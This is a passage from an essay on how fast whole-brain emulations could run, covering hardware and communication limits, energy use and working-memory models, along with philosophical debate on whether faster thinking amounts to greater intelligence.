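| 7. Proteome | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

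The fast trend was too optimistic. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, but machines of its class cost about $600 million. The figure for spiking networks may also be too low, since it seems to be based on one operation per connection per update, while the roadmap's table lists ten. A virtual environment for all the senses would add several hundred trillion operations per second, which is negligible compared with what simulating the brain requires.

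Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low figures are for simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and the high ones for neurons with five compartments and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Simulating all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would therefore take roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics processor can perform that many operations, but its 288 gigabytes of memory are not enough.

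If emulating a human neuron takes the same computing resources as emulating a mouse neuron, the human brain's 86 billion neurons need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Human neurons may need more, because synapses account for most of the computation and the largest mapped samples of cortex contain about 9,400 synapses per cell in the human and 4,400 per neuron in the mouse. However, one study found that macaque neurons receive two to five times fewer inputs than mouse neurons, which suggests that human neurons may need less.

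The level of detail in each simulated neuron could affect the computation needed much more than the choice of species. Some researchers think a neuron needs hundreds of compartments, and going from five to 500 would multiply the computation by about 100. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed around 10,000 per neuron, which explains much of the gap between their estimate of 10²² and the newer figures. Neither of the 2025 estimates includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built to those specifications could not form lasting memories.

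Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, even when nothing is happening. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which can reduce the total computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. It saves less when many neurons are firing, and it is hard to apply to detailed neuron models, in which voltages change continuously.

### The throughput ceiling

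If a computer can do C operations per second and the emulation needs D for real time, then

s ≤ C / D.

LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has 22,680 nodes (separate computers linked by a network), each with a peak of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. C is therefore about 2.7 × 10¹⁸, which limits s to about 8 for the five-compartment model and 106 for the simple one. Clusters built for AI have higher peaks because they use less precise numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 graphics processors, at over 10²⁰, which would allow an s of about 290 for the five-compartment model and 3,900 for the simple one.

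Real programs fall far short of these peaks. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation on LineShine with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1% of the peak for the 18,432 nodes it used. At that efficiency, all of LineShine would run the simple model at roughly real time and the five-compartment model at about a tenth of that speed.

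Processors running an emulation spend most of their time waiting for data, because each spike requires only a little arithmetic but arrives unpredictably and affects neurons whose records are scattered across memory. Forecasts of emulation speed based only on the growth in processing power will therefore probably be too high. Processing power has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips only 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about four years for processing power but almost fourteen for bandwidth between chips.

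### The communication ceiling

Suppose that engineers divide an emulation among many processors. Let d be the shortest delay, in brain time, between a spike on one processor and its effect on another. Each processor can compute d seconds of brain activity on its own, and then they must all exchange spikes. If an exchange takes L seconds of outside time, then d seconds of brain activity take at least L seconds to compute, and

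s ≤ d / L.

With a delay of 1 millisecond and an exchange time of 1 microsecond, s is at most 1,000, however many processors the engineers add. If the processors alternate between computing and communicating, the two costs add up:

1/s = D/C + L/d.

A machine whose two ceilings were both 1,000 would then reach only 500. Doing both at once would bring it closer to 1,000.

A microsecond is realistic for one message, since Feng and colleagues report a measured time of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop across LineShine's network. But a full exchange involves many messages. In their simulation, each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The messages were about 357 bytes, but network links work efficiently only with packets of several kilobytes. If an exchange took 100 microseconds, s could not exceed 10. Some models also use shorter delays. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal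 network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) simulates a cortical circuit whose shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, which lowers the ceiling tenfold.

Longer delays between distant regions give the computer considerably more time to deliver spikes. A spike that takes 20 milliseconds to cross the brain can take up to 20 microseconds to cross the computer at s = 1,000. In CerebroSim, the average message had about 76 simulation steps to reach its destination, though the most urgent had only one. The program sends urgent spikes first and uses spare network capacity to send others early. This scheduling and a reduction in unnecessary messages made the whole simulation run 59% to 262% faster than it did with a standard communication method.

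Engineers can also put neurons with fast connections on the same chip. If the shortest neural delay between chips were then 10 milliseconds, the maximum speedup would rise to 10,000 times. Engineers can't keep every fast connection on one chip, because the cortex is a continuous sheet and any way of dividing it separates some neighbours. Gap junctions are the hardest connections to split between chips, since they pass electrical signals almost instantly.

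### Clock rates and nerve speeds

A processor does far less in one clock cycle than a neuron does between spikes, so the ratio of their rates doesn't show how fast an emulation could run. Processors run at 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. People often cite this ten-million-fold difference to argue that emulations could run millions of times faster than brains. On Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a processor core that completes one operation per cycle could run a single neuron 500 to 6,700 times faster than life, but would have no time left for the other 86 billion, which in a brain all work at once. Running the whole brain ten million times faster would take 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second, the peak output of 100,000 to 1.3 million LineShine supercomputers.

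A similar argument estimates the speed-up by comparing nerve signals, which travel at about 100 metres a second at best, with electronic or optical signals, which approach the speed of light. The ratio is about three million, but supercomputers are much larger than brains, so their signals have farther to travel. A fast nerve signal travels the length of a brain in about 1.7 milliseconds, and light crosses a 30-metre hall in 0.1 microseconds, which reduces the ratio to about 17,000. Using LineShine's actual time for one hop reduces it to about 1,600. Between neighbouring neurons, the speed of nerve fibres matters even less, because most of the delay occurs at the synapse.

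Neither argument shows that a million-fold speed-up is impossible. At s = 1,000,000, a delay of 1 millisecond lasts 1 nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. Processors exchanging spikes that quickly would have to be within 30 centimetres of one another, and closer in practice, because signals in wires and fibres travel slower than light in a vacuum and switches add delay. A computer the size of a brain could meet this limit, but it would also have to do at least 3 × 10²² operations per second in that space and get rid of the heat. That would take a very different kind of hardware, and we can infer little from the clock rate of today's processors about whether anyone can build it.

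### Measured speeds

The simulations in the table have all run on real hardware, though none is an emulation of a particular brain.

| Model and hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 1/578 |
| Human-scale brain, 14,012 graphics processors | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 1/119 to 1/65 |
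| Mouse cortex, Fugaku supercomputer | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Many compartments per neuron | 1/32 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 32 graphics processors | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Integrate-and-fire | 1/15 |
| Cortical circuit, SpiNNaker | 80,000 | 300 million | Integrate-and-fire | 1 |
| Cortical circuit, two ordinary servers | 80,000 | 300 million | Integrate-and-fire | 1.7 |

The human-scale brain is the Fudan University model, whose speed varied with how often its neurons fired. The mouse cortex is much smaller but more detailed. It covers 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), which worked on it with the Allen Institute. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that the mouse simulation takes about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. Fitting a model into a computer is easier than running it fast, and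 Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on the full Fugaku system.

The macaque model is a good example of this difference. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, cut the time to set up the network from 686 seconds to 55 but barely sped up the simulation itself. They identify communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. They also project that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but that projection doesn't cover speed.

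CerebroSim has more synapses than any other model in the table, but Feng and colleagues report its arithmetic rate instead of its speed relative to a brain. When they enlarged the brain model and the computer together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency. Running the same full-size model on four times as many nodes made it almost four times faster. But when they spread a model of half a brain over all 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71%, because each node had too little computing to do while messages were in transit. Adding more and more nodes to speed up a whole-brain model will eventually cause the same problem.

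CerebroSim also saves memory by regenerating its synapses instead of storing them. They are random and never change, so the program can use a formula to recreate the same ones whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation of a particular person could not save memory this way, because that person's synapses don't follow a formula and they change as the person learns.

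Kurth and colleagues simulated a circuit faster than real time on ordinary servers, but the circuit covers less than a square millimetre of cortex and has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain. They switched learning off, though their software allows it. In 2018, an earlier version of the same software, on older hardware, took at least 2.5 seconds to simulate each second of the circuit's activity.

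### Hardware designed for neurons

"Neuromorphic" computers have circuits designed for spiking networks. SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, uses many small processors and a network that passes spikes between them. It simulated the cortical circuit in real time in 2019, before ordinary servers did. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes true real time, in which the machine finishes every step on schedule, from real time on average, in which some steps are late and others early. An emulation that controls a robot needs true real time, because a late signal could make the robot fall over even if the computer then caught up.

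Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have run the fly's network of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips. The network, which used simple model neurons, ran orders of magnitude faster than in a conventional simulation, with the largest gains when few neurons were active. The comparison is between two computers, so it does not give a value for s. Intel's larger Hala Point system has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, but it would hold only about 1% of the neurons in a human brain.

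BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, is the clearest case of a large speed-up. Each of its neurons is a small analogue circuit whose voltage follows similar equations to a real neuron's, but runs about 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000) on the second-generation chip. All the circuits run at once, so adding neurons does not increase any processor's arithmetic. But every neuron needs its own circuit, and a chip has only 512, so a human brain would take about 170 million chips. Signals would also have to travel between them quickly. At this speed, a 1-millisecond delay in the brain lasts 1 microsecond, which is about as long as one hop across LineShine's network. BrainScaleS does not show that hardware can connect a whole brain at that speed.

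### Energy per subjective hour

The energy an emulation uses in one subjective hour is its power consumption divided by s, its speed relative to real time. Kurth and colleagues' fastest single server drew about 0.53 kilowatts, including its idle power, and ran the cortical circuit at about 1.5 times real time. That comes to 0.35 kilowatt-hours per subjective hour for 80,000 neurons.

Counting synaptic events, each the arrival of one spike at one synapse, gives a better estimate for a human brain. The server used 0.33 microjoules per event. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses and each receives one spike a second, a real-time emulation would draw 33 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. Each subjective hour would use 33 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $3,300 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Typical firing rates in human recordings range from 0.5 to 4 spikes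 a second, so the true figure could be anywhere from half to four times as large, and a model with more compartments would use still more energy.

Running an emulation faster does not necessarily use more energy per subjective hour. The server was most energy-efficient with all its cores in use, because it finished sooner and so drew idle power for less time. But adding a second server made the circuit run only 20% to 25% faster and raised the energy per event by 45%.

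If energy per event stayed constant, power would rise in proportion to s. An emulation at s = 1,000 would draw 33 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors, and the same electricity could run a thousand emulations in real time. At s = 1,000,000 it would draw 33 terawatts, more than the world's current rate of energy use. Very fast emulations would therefore need much more efficient hardware. There is plenty of room for improvement, since even after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the computer would use more than a thousand times as much energy per synaptic event as a brain does.

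## What a uniform speed-up changes inside the emulation

Suppose a human emulation runs at s = 100, with every process in it sped up by the same factor. It can then think for a hundred subjective hours in one outside hour, but it will not think any better in those hours than it did before.

### The same thoughts, sooner

Let x(t) be the complete state of a brain at time t, and let u(t) be the signals that reach it from the senses. The state changes according to some rule f:

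dx/dt = f(x, u(t)).

A uniformly faster copy, y, reaches in t seconds the state that the original would reach in s × t seconds:

y(t) = x(st).

Differentiating both sides gives the rule that the copy follows:

dy/dt = s · f(y, u(st)).

The factor s makes everything change faster but leaves the rule f unchanged, so the copy passes through the same states in the same order. If the original would have solved a puzzle in an hour after two false starts, at s = 100 the copy makes the same two false starts and finds the same solution in 36 seconds.

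This holds only if the inputs speed up too, because the equation contains u(st) rather than u(t). They do in a virtual environment that runs on the emulation's own clock. In a conversation with somebody outside, the inputs don't speed up, so running the emulation faster changes what it thinks as well as when.

A uniform speed-up changes nothing inside the emulation, because the program's rules don't refer to outside time. If a simulated neuron's voltage takes 20 milliseconds of brain time to settle, a faster computer gets through those 20 milliseconds sooner, along with everything else that happens in them.

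Suppose that at s = 1 the emulated translator from the start of the report translates a page an hour, makes one mistake every two pages, learns ten new words an hour and forgets half of them within a day. She can keep about four items in mind at once, which *A unique neural signature of long-term memory encoding from EEG inter-electrode correlation* gives as the usual estimate for people.

| | At s = 1 | At s = 100, by her clock | At s = 100, by an outside clock |
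|---|---|---|---|
| Items held in mind | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Words learned per hour | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time to forget half of them | 24 hours | 24 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| Mistakes per hour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Mistakes per page | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By the outside clock, rates are a hundred times higher and durations a hundred times shorter. Quantities that don't involve time, such as the number of items held in mind or the number of mistakes on a page, are the same by either clock.

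### Noise and uneven timing

Brains are noisy, so the derivation needs a small extension. Let W be a random walk and σ the strength of the noise:

dx = f dt + σ dW.

The faster copy then follows

dy = s f dt + √s σ dB,

where B is another random walk of the same kind. The noise grows only with the square root of s because random pushes partly cancel one another. The copy no longer has to follow the same path as the original, but it has the same chance of following any given path. It is therefore as likely as the original to find the solution, and as likely to make each mistake.

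A software emulation gets this scaling right because it draws its random numbers at each step of brain time. With the same random numbers, it could repeat the original run exactly. Analogue hardware might get the scaling wrong. If its circuits produce noise of a fixed strength per outside second, the random disturbance that builds up over a subjective second is about 32 times smaller at s = 1,000 than at s = 1. The emulated brain would then be steadier than it should be, unless engineers added the missing noise.

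Uneven hardware timing is harmless if it affects the whole emulation equally. A computer might run at s = 100 for a minute, stall for an hour and then run at s = 50. The emulation still passes through the same states in the same order, and it could discover the stall only by checking an outside clock.

The trouble starts when parts of the emulation run at different speeds. Each part i then has its own factor:

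dy_i/dt = s_i · f_i.

If these factors differ, no single rescaling of time will make the emulation match the original brain. Most large simulations avoid this by making their processors wait for one another. Hardware that doesn't wait may deliver some spikes late, which matters for synapses whose learning depends on the order of spikes to within five milliseconds. At s = 1,000, that is five microseconds of outside time, so a message a few microseconds late could weaken a synapse that should have grown stronger. Occasional random delays would act like extra noise, but consistent delays between the same two regions would unintentionally change how the emulated brain is built.

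### Why faster processing goes with higher ability

Research on people seems to contradict this, because people who process information faster also tend to have better memory and reasoning. In *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition*, Salthouse (1996) argues that slower processing is a major reason why adults score lower on tests of memory, reasoning and spatial ability as they get older. In an earlier review, he found that age accounted for almost 16% of the variation in cognitive scores, but only 3% to 4% after he adjusted for speed.

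One of the two mechanisms Salthouse proposes is the limited time mechanism, in which slow early operations use up the time that later ones need. It matters mainly when something outside the task limits the time, such as the end of an exam.

The simultaneity mechanism concerns whether partial results are available at the same time. Solving a problem often means combining several of them, and if processing is slow, the early ones may fade or be displaced before the later ones are ready. Extra time in an exam doesn't help, because the early results still fade. Salthouse quotes a psychologist named Lemmon, who suggested in 1927 that people who form connections quickly have more brain centres active at once, because the later centres start up before the earlier ones have died down.

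A uniform speed-up helps with limited time whenever the outside world sets the limit, since a one-hour exam lasts a hundred subjective hours at s = 100. The simultaneity mechanism looks more promising, because it would raise ability even without a deadline. But suppose that a partial result lasts D seconds and each operation takes P seconds. The number of results available together is then roughly

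N = D / P.

If results last 2 seconds and operations take 0.4 seconds, five results are available together. An older person whose operations take 0.5 seconds has only four. Salthouse cites research suggesting that adults of all ages forget at about the same rate, so the operation time P grows with age while the duration of results D hardly changes. By contrast, running an emulation at s = 100 shortens both times by the same factor. Results last 20 milliseconds and operations take 4 milliseconds, so five results are still available.

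So there is no real conflict, because people differ in how fast some of their mental processes run relative to others, and no study has compared people whose entire brains run at different speeds. One partial exception is Salthouse's point that information can also go out of date before a slow thinker has finished using it. A faster emulation would gain there, because how soon the information goes out of date depends on the outside world.

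*The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* discusses a link between how fast people search their short-term memory and how much it can hold. One explanation is that they must cycle through every item within a fixed time. If so, faster search alone would make room for more items, but a uniform speed-up would shorten the available time in proportion and leave capacity unchanged.

### Seven items in a brain wave

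In 1995 the neuroscientists John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed a model of short-term memory in which this window is one cycle of a brain rhythm. Groups of neurons become more and less excitable in regular waves. In the model, a slow wave of about 6 cycles a second (called theta) contains several fast waves of about 40 cycles a second (gamma), and each fast wave holds one item. *Controlling Working Memory Operations by Selective Gating* explains how the items persist. After a neuron fires, its voltage gradually climbs, which makes it fire again during the next slow wave. The number of items that fit is the ratio of the two frequencies:

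N = 40 / 6 ≈ 7.

The table shows what happens to this number if engineers double the speed of one rhythm or both.

| What speeds up | Fast rhythm (per second) | Slow rhythm (per second) | Items held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Both rhythms | 80 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Fast rhythm only | 80 | 6 | 13.3 |
| Slow rhythm only | 40 | 12 | 3.3 |

A uniform speed-up doesn't change how many items the emulation can hold in memory. Doubling only the fast rhythm would let it hold about thirteen items, while doubling only the slow one would halve its capacity.

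Other models replace the rhythms with different mechanisms but still give the capacity as a ratio of two times. In the one that *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* describes, each item has its own group of neurons, and the groups take turns to fire in bursts. The capacity is the longest time an item can wait for its next turn, T_max, divided by the time between successive bursts, T_b. The wait depends on how quickly synapses recover after use:

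T_max ≈ τ_d ln[(τ_f / τ_d) / (1 − U₀)].

Here τ_d and τ_f are the times over which two short-term changes in a synapse fade, and U₀ has no units. Speeding everything up divides τ_d, τ_f and T_b by s. The ratio inside the logarithm doesn't change, so T_max is also divided by s, and the capacity stays the same. The conclusion about uniform speed-up therefore doesn't depend on the rhythm model being right. *Segmentation algorithms and modeling of recurrent bursting events* (2024) puts the capacity at about four items, using a similar calculation.

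### How the rhythm model has fared

Several experiments have tested selective acceleration on a small scale by trying to change the speed of one rhythm in living people. In *The speed of parietal theta frequency drives visuospatial working memory capacity*, Wolinski, Cooper and colleagues (2018) passed a weak alternating current through the scalp while volunteers remembered the colours of four to six squares. If the current pulls the slow rhythm towards its own frequency, each cycle should have room for more items at 4 cycles a second than at 7 cycles a second.

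Compared with sham stimulation, the slower current raised the estimated capacity by 0.36 items and the faster one lowered it by 0.43. This happened only for squares on the side of the screen that the stimulated half of the brain handles. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the total difference of 0.8 items is small. Wolinski and colleagues expected about two, although the model predicts about four with a fast rhythm of 40 cycles a second. They suggest that the current was too weak to control the rhythm fully. The group that showed the effect had only 16 people, and a second group of 16 with a different arrangement of electrodes showed none.

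Later studies give mixed support. *Enhancing memory capacity by experimentally slowing theta frequency oscillations using combined EEG-tACS* reports better memory after stimulation one cycle a second below each person's own slow rhythm, but only on a visual task done immediately afterwards. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of Visual Working Memory Performance via Different Theta Frequency Stimulations*, found that the faster current reduced how many items people remembered, as the model predicts, while the slower one mainly made the memories more precise. For the fast rhythm, *80 Hz but not 40 Hz, transcranial alternating current stimulation* reports that the higher frequency increased visual memory capacity. Ociepka, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation*, tested 62 people on three tasks and found no effect. However,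 they used 5.5 cycles a second, near the middle of the slow rhythm's range, so their result is weak evidence about slowing it down or speeding it up.

The most direct test partly contradicts the model. Liebe, Niediek and colleagues (2025), in *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory*, recorded 1,420 neurons in 16 epilepsy patients as they remembered the order of four pictures. As the model predicts, the point in the slow wave at which a neuron fired depended on its picture's place in the sequence, and this pattern was clear only when patients answered correctly. But the neurons did not fire in the order of the pictures. Artificial networks trained on a similar task behaved the same way. Ueli Rutishauser, who reviewed the study for the journal, told The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* that "a new model is needed to understand how order memory works". Liebe and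 colleagues suggest that the firing order depends on how the interval between pictures compares with the length of the slow wave. A uniform speed-up would preserve that relationship only if the pictures also came faster.

In a rival model, a whole burst of fast waves holds one item, and each item needs refreshing every few slow waves. *Working Memory and Cross-Frequency Coupling of Neuronal Oscillations* notes that slowing the slow rhythm might then reduce capacity, although longer bursts could compensate by strengthening each memory. The match with seven items is also less impressive now that most estimates are nearer four, and *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that it may be only a numerical resemblance. Keitel, Keitel and colleagues (2025), in *Brain rhythms in cognition*, leave open whether short-term memory needs rhythms at all.

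### Speeding up only some parts

This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to improve an emulation by speeding up part of it. Speeding up the slow rhythm would shrink the emulation's memory if the original model is right, but might enlarge it if the rival model is right, because each item would be refreshed sooner.

Engineers would also need a way to change one rhythm on its own. According to Keitel and colleagues, a rhythm's frequency depends on the strength of the excitatory input, the travel time of signals and how long inhibition lasts. None of these affects memory alone. Shortening inhibition, for example, would affect everything else the same neurons do. Other processes also have their own timing. According to *Mechanistic role of alpha oscillations in a computational model of working memory*, a neuron's excitability in the Lisman and Idiart model peaks about 120 milliseconds after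 it fires. If the slow rhythm ran at 12 cycles a second, the next wave would arrive after 83 milliseconds, before the neuron's excitability peaked.

Learning could suffer as well. Keitel and colleagues describe a form of learning that links neurons if they fire within about 25 milliseconds of each other, roughly the length of one fast wave. If the fast rhythm ran twice as fast, two waves would fit in that time, so the emulation might link each item in a sequence to the next two and muddle their order. This could make it worse at learning a phone number, even if it could hold thirteen digits in mind.

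Engineers can speed up a whole emulation without knowing any of this, but to speed up one part safely, they need to understand what it does and which other parts rely on its timing. An emulation would make that understanding easier to get. Chalmers suggests, in a reply to critics, that brute-force emulation could come first and the theory later, once researchers can experiment on the emulation. For example, they could double the frequency of one rhythm in a copy, test the copy's memory and compare it with the original's. Any improvement would come from the change to the mind's design.

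### Insiders, outsiders and the word "intelligence"

According to Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a society of uploaded people whose virtual world speeds up along with them would notice nothing unless they could see out. In that case, the real world would appear to slow down, and the people in it would seem "slower (but not dumber)".

The humans outside would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. They could record it and play it back slowly, but they would fall further behind. At s = 1,000, an hour's recording would take almost six weeks to watch. Hutter thinks the society would eventually look like random noise to them, partly because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Speed alone would not have that effect. A slowed-down recording of the translator would show an ordinary translator at work. It would become incomprehensible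 only if she or her society had changed in other ways.

Hutter also considers speeding up a mind but not its surroundings, which is closer to the case of an emulation that works for ordinary people. Such a mind receives less information per subjective hour but has more time to think about it. He expects its decisions to improve, up to some limit set by the information available.

Chalmers assumes that speed alone is not intelligence, so he distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an "intelligence explosion", which people often conflate. In a speed explosion, computer designers run on the processors they design. If each doubling of speed takes them two subjective years, the first takes two outside years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would eventually end the process, but until then the designers would keep getting faster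 without necessarily becoming more intelligent. In an intelligence explosion, each generation designs a more intelligent one. Either explosion could in principle happen without the other.

If we measure capacity per subjective hour, this assumption is more than a choice of words. The derivation supports it, because a uniformly faster emulation does exactly what it would have done at its original speed, provided its inputs speed up by the same factor.

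When a task has an outside deadline, the assumption fits poorly with another that Chalmers makes, that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. The translator can meet her publisher's twelve-hour deadline at s = 100 but not at s = 1, so a publisher who went by behaviour would call her more capable at the higher speed. Chalmers could reply that we should judge her by her own clock, but that is a further decision about how to use the word, and the publisher would still get the translation on time only at s = 100.

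Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same outputs for the same inputs. He does not settle the question. He finds it hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence, partly because many programs give better answers when they can do more computation. Running such a program faster lets it do more computation before a deadline, which improves its answer.

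The assumption is useful in Chalmers's larger argument because it rules out counting a fast copy of an ordinary person as an intelligence beyond the human level. The argument therefore needs another route to that level, and Chalmers thinks fast emulations might help find that route sooner. But we can't determine by definition which problems the translator could solve with a thousand more subjective years.

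## Whether more time can make up for lesser ability

Running an emulation uniformly faster fits more thoughts into each hour of outside time without changing the thoughts themselves. Given enough time, an ordinary mind might manage anything a better one could, or there might be things it would never manage.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, leaned towards the second view. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, though he found it hard to say precisely what that would be like. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

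1. Speeding up a mind gives it more time but does not make it a different kind of mind.
2. Some insights are beyond a dog, however much time it has.
3. Other possible minds may be as far above ours as ours are above a dog's.
4. So some insights may be beyond a human emulation, however fast it runs.

The claim about dogs is hard to doubt. Hutter notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms and not just faster, even if we can't pinpoint what makes the difference. The argument is open to attack where it compares dogs with people. Dogs show that a mind can have limits that speed doesn't remove, but we need some further reason to think that human minds have such limits too.

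### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best at tasks they can split up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom explains the last by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

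A fast mind can usually match a comparable group, because it doesn't have to divide the work or spend time on communication. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner. Groups have the advantage of varied knowledge and approaches, but a hundred fresh copies of one emulation would lack that variety.

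Bostrom also distinguishes direct reach, the tasks a mind is good at itself, from indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do by first creating another kind of mind. He thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. If he is right, more time can make up for lesser ability indirectly. The emulated translator might never decipher her unknown script, but she could use her extra centuries to design a mind that would.

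A dog's mind run faster would still never design anything, so it could not use the extra time to build a more capable mind. Bostrom's claim therefore requires a threshold of ability, somewhere between dogs and people, above which a mind can build minds more capable than itself.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, puts a threshold in much the same place and draws a stronger conclusion. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that people can in principle understand anything that any other being can. His reasoning goes like this:

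1. A brain is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. So its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and technology can add both.
3. People are "universal explainers", able to create whatever explanatory knowledge a problem requires.
4. So no other mind could grasp an explanation that people could never reach.

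The premise about hardware is fairly secure if the brain's activity is computable. No physical computer has infinite memory, but in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch points out that an ordinary computer behaves exactly like a universal one until it breaks down or runs out of space. He concedes that some problems remain out of reach in practice, such as versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of towns) that we couldn't solve in the age of the universe.

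The premise about explanation is much less secure, and the one about hardware doesn't establish it. Chalmers, replying to a different critic, notes that a single class of computer covers a huge range of intelligence, from mice to apes to ordinary people to Einstein. Deutsch would agree that universal hardware is not enough, because he says such a machine lacks knowledge. He then has to show that people can always create the knowledge they need. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raises the difficulty that if there were something no human could think of, no human could produce it as a counterexample.

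Deutsch's main argument for the premise is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the same page quotes. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, part of the world is inexplicable, which he thinks amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

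That second step does not follow. An explanation could be entirely natural and still be too intricate for a human mind to form, though another kind of mind might find it easy. Our inability to form it would reflect a limit of human brains and would not imply anything supernatural.

Deutsch and Vinge hardly disagree about dogs. Deutsch holds that animals act on very sophisticated programs in their genes and never create explanations, so more time would not help them. He thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron, though he says this would be highly immoral. On his account, a dog lacks the right program, and faster hardware would only run its existing program faster.

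Patel questions whether creativity is all or nothing. He describes a cat that has never seen another cat open a door, but climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle. This looks like forming a theory and testing it. If a cat can have limited creativity, people's creativity may be less limited but still not unlimited. Deutsch replies that the program that lets a cat jump onto branches could also get it onto a door handle. Both explanations fit the cat's behavior, so the example doesn't settle whether creativity comes in degrees.

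### Whether people are like the dog

The dog in Vinge's example has no language, writing or mathematics, so after a thousand years it has no notes from earlier years to work from. A person can write down a result, build on it the next day, and find a mistake in it ten years later.

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) distinguish bare brains from brains supported by tools to argue against "mysterians", who believe that some problems will permanently defeat us. They emphasise that people can combine tools without any obvious limit, and say a mysterian ought to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to a solution. The Next Web (2019) gives a popular version of the argument, comparing thought with perception. Nobody can see X-rays or gravitational waves unaided, but instruments detect both.

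This is a good reason not to infer our limits from a dog's. But nobody could check every possible combination, so we can learn little from the fact that mysterians haven't. They could equally ask for proof that some combination will always work.

Even if Deutsch is right, extra time may go unused. Patel cites a literacy survey that put 21% to 24% of Americans at its lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch says yes, except for people with brain defects. For everyone else he thinks the obstacles are existing ideas, culture and motivation. He mentions Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. A thousand subjective years would not obviously change that. Deutsch's universality concerns what a mind is capable of, so an employer paying to speed up an emulation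 can't use it to predict what the emulation will do.

### What a million-fold speed-up buys by a deadline

With a deadline, the value of speed depends on how fast the required effort grows with the size of the problem. If solving a problem of size n takes effort proportional to nᵏ, a speed-up of s multiplies the largest solvable size by s^(1/k). If the effort doubles with each extra item, the same speed-up adds only log₂ s items.

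| How effort grows | Example | Gain at s = 1,000 | Gain at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | Reading every page in an archive | 1,000 times as many pages | 1,000,000 times as many |
| With the square of size | Comparing every page with every other | 32 times as many pages | 1,000 times as many |
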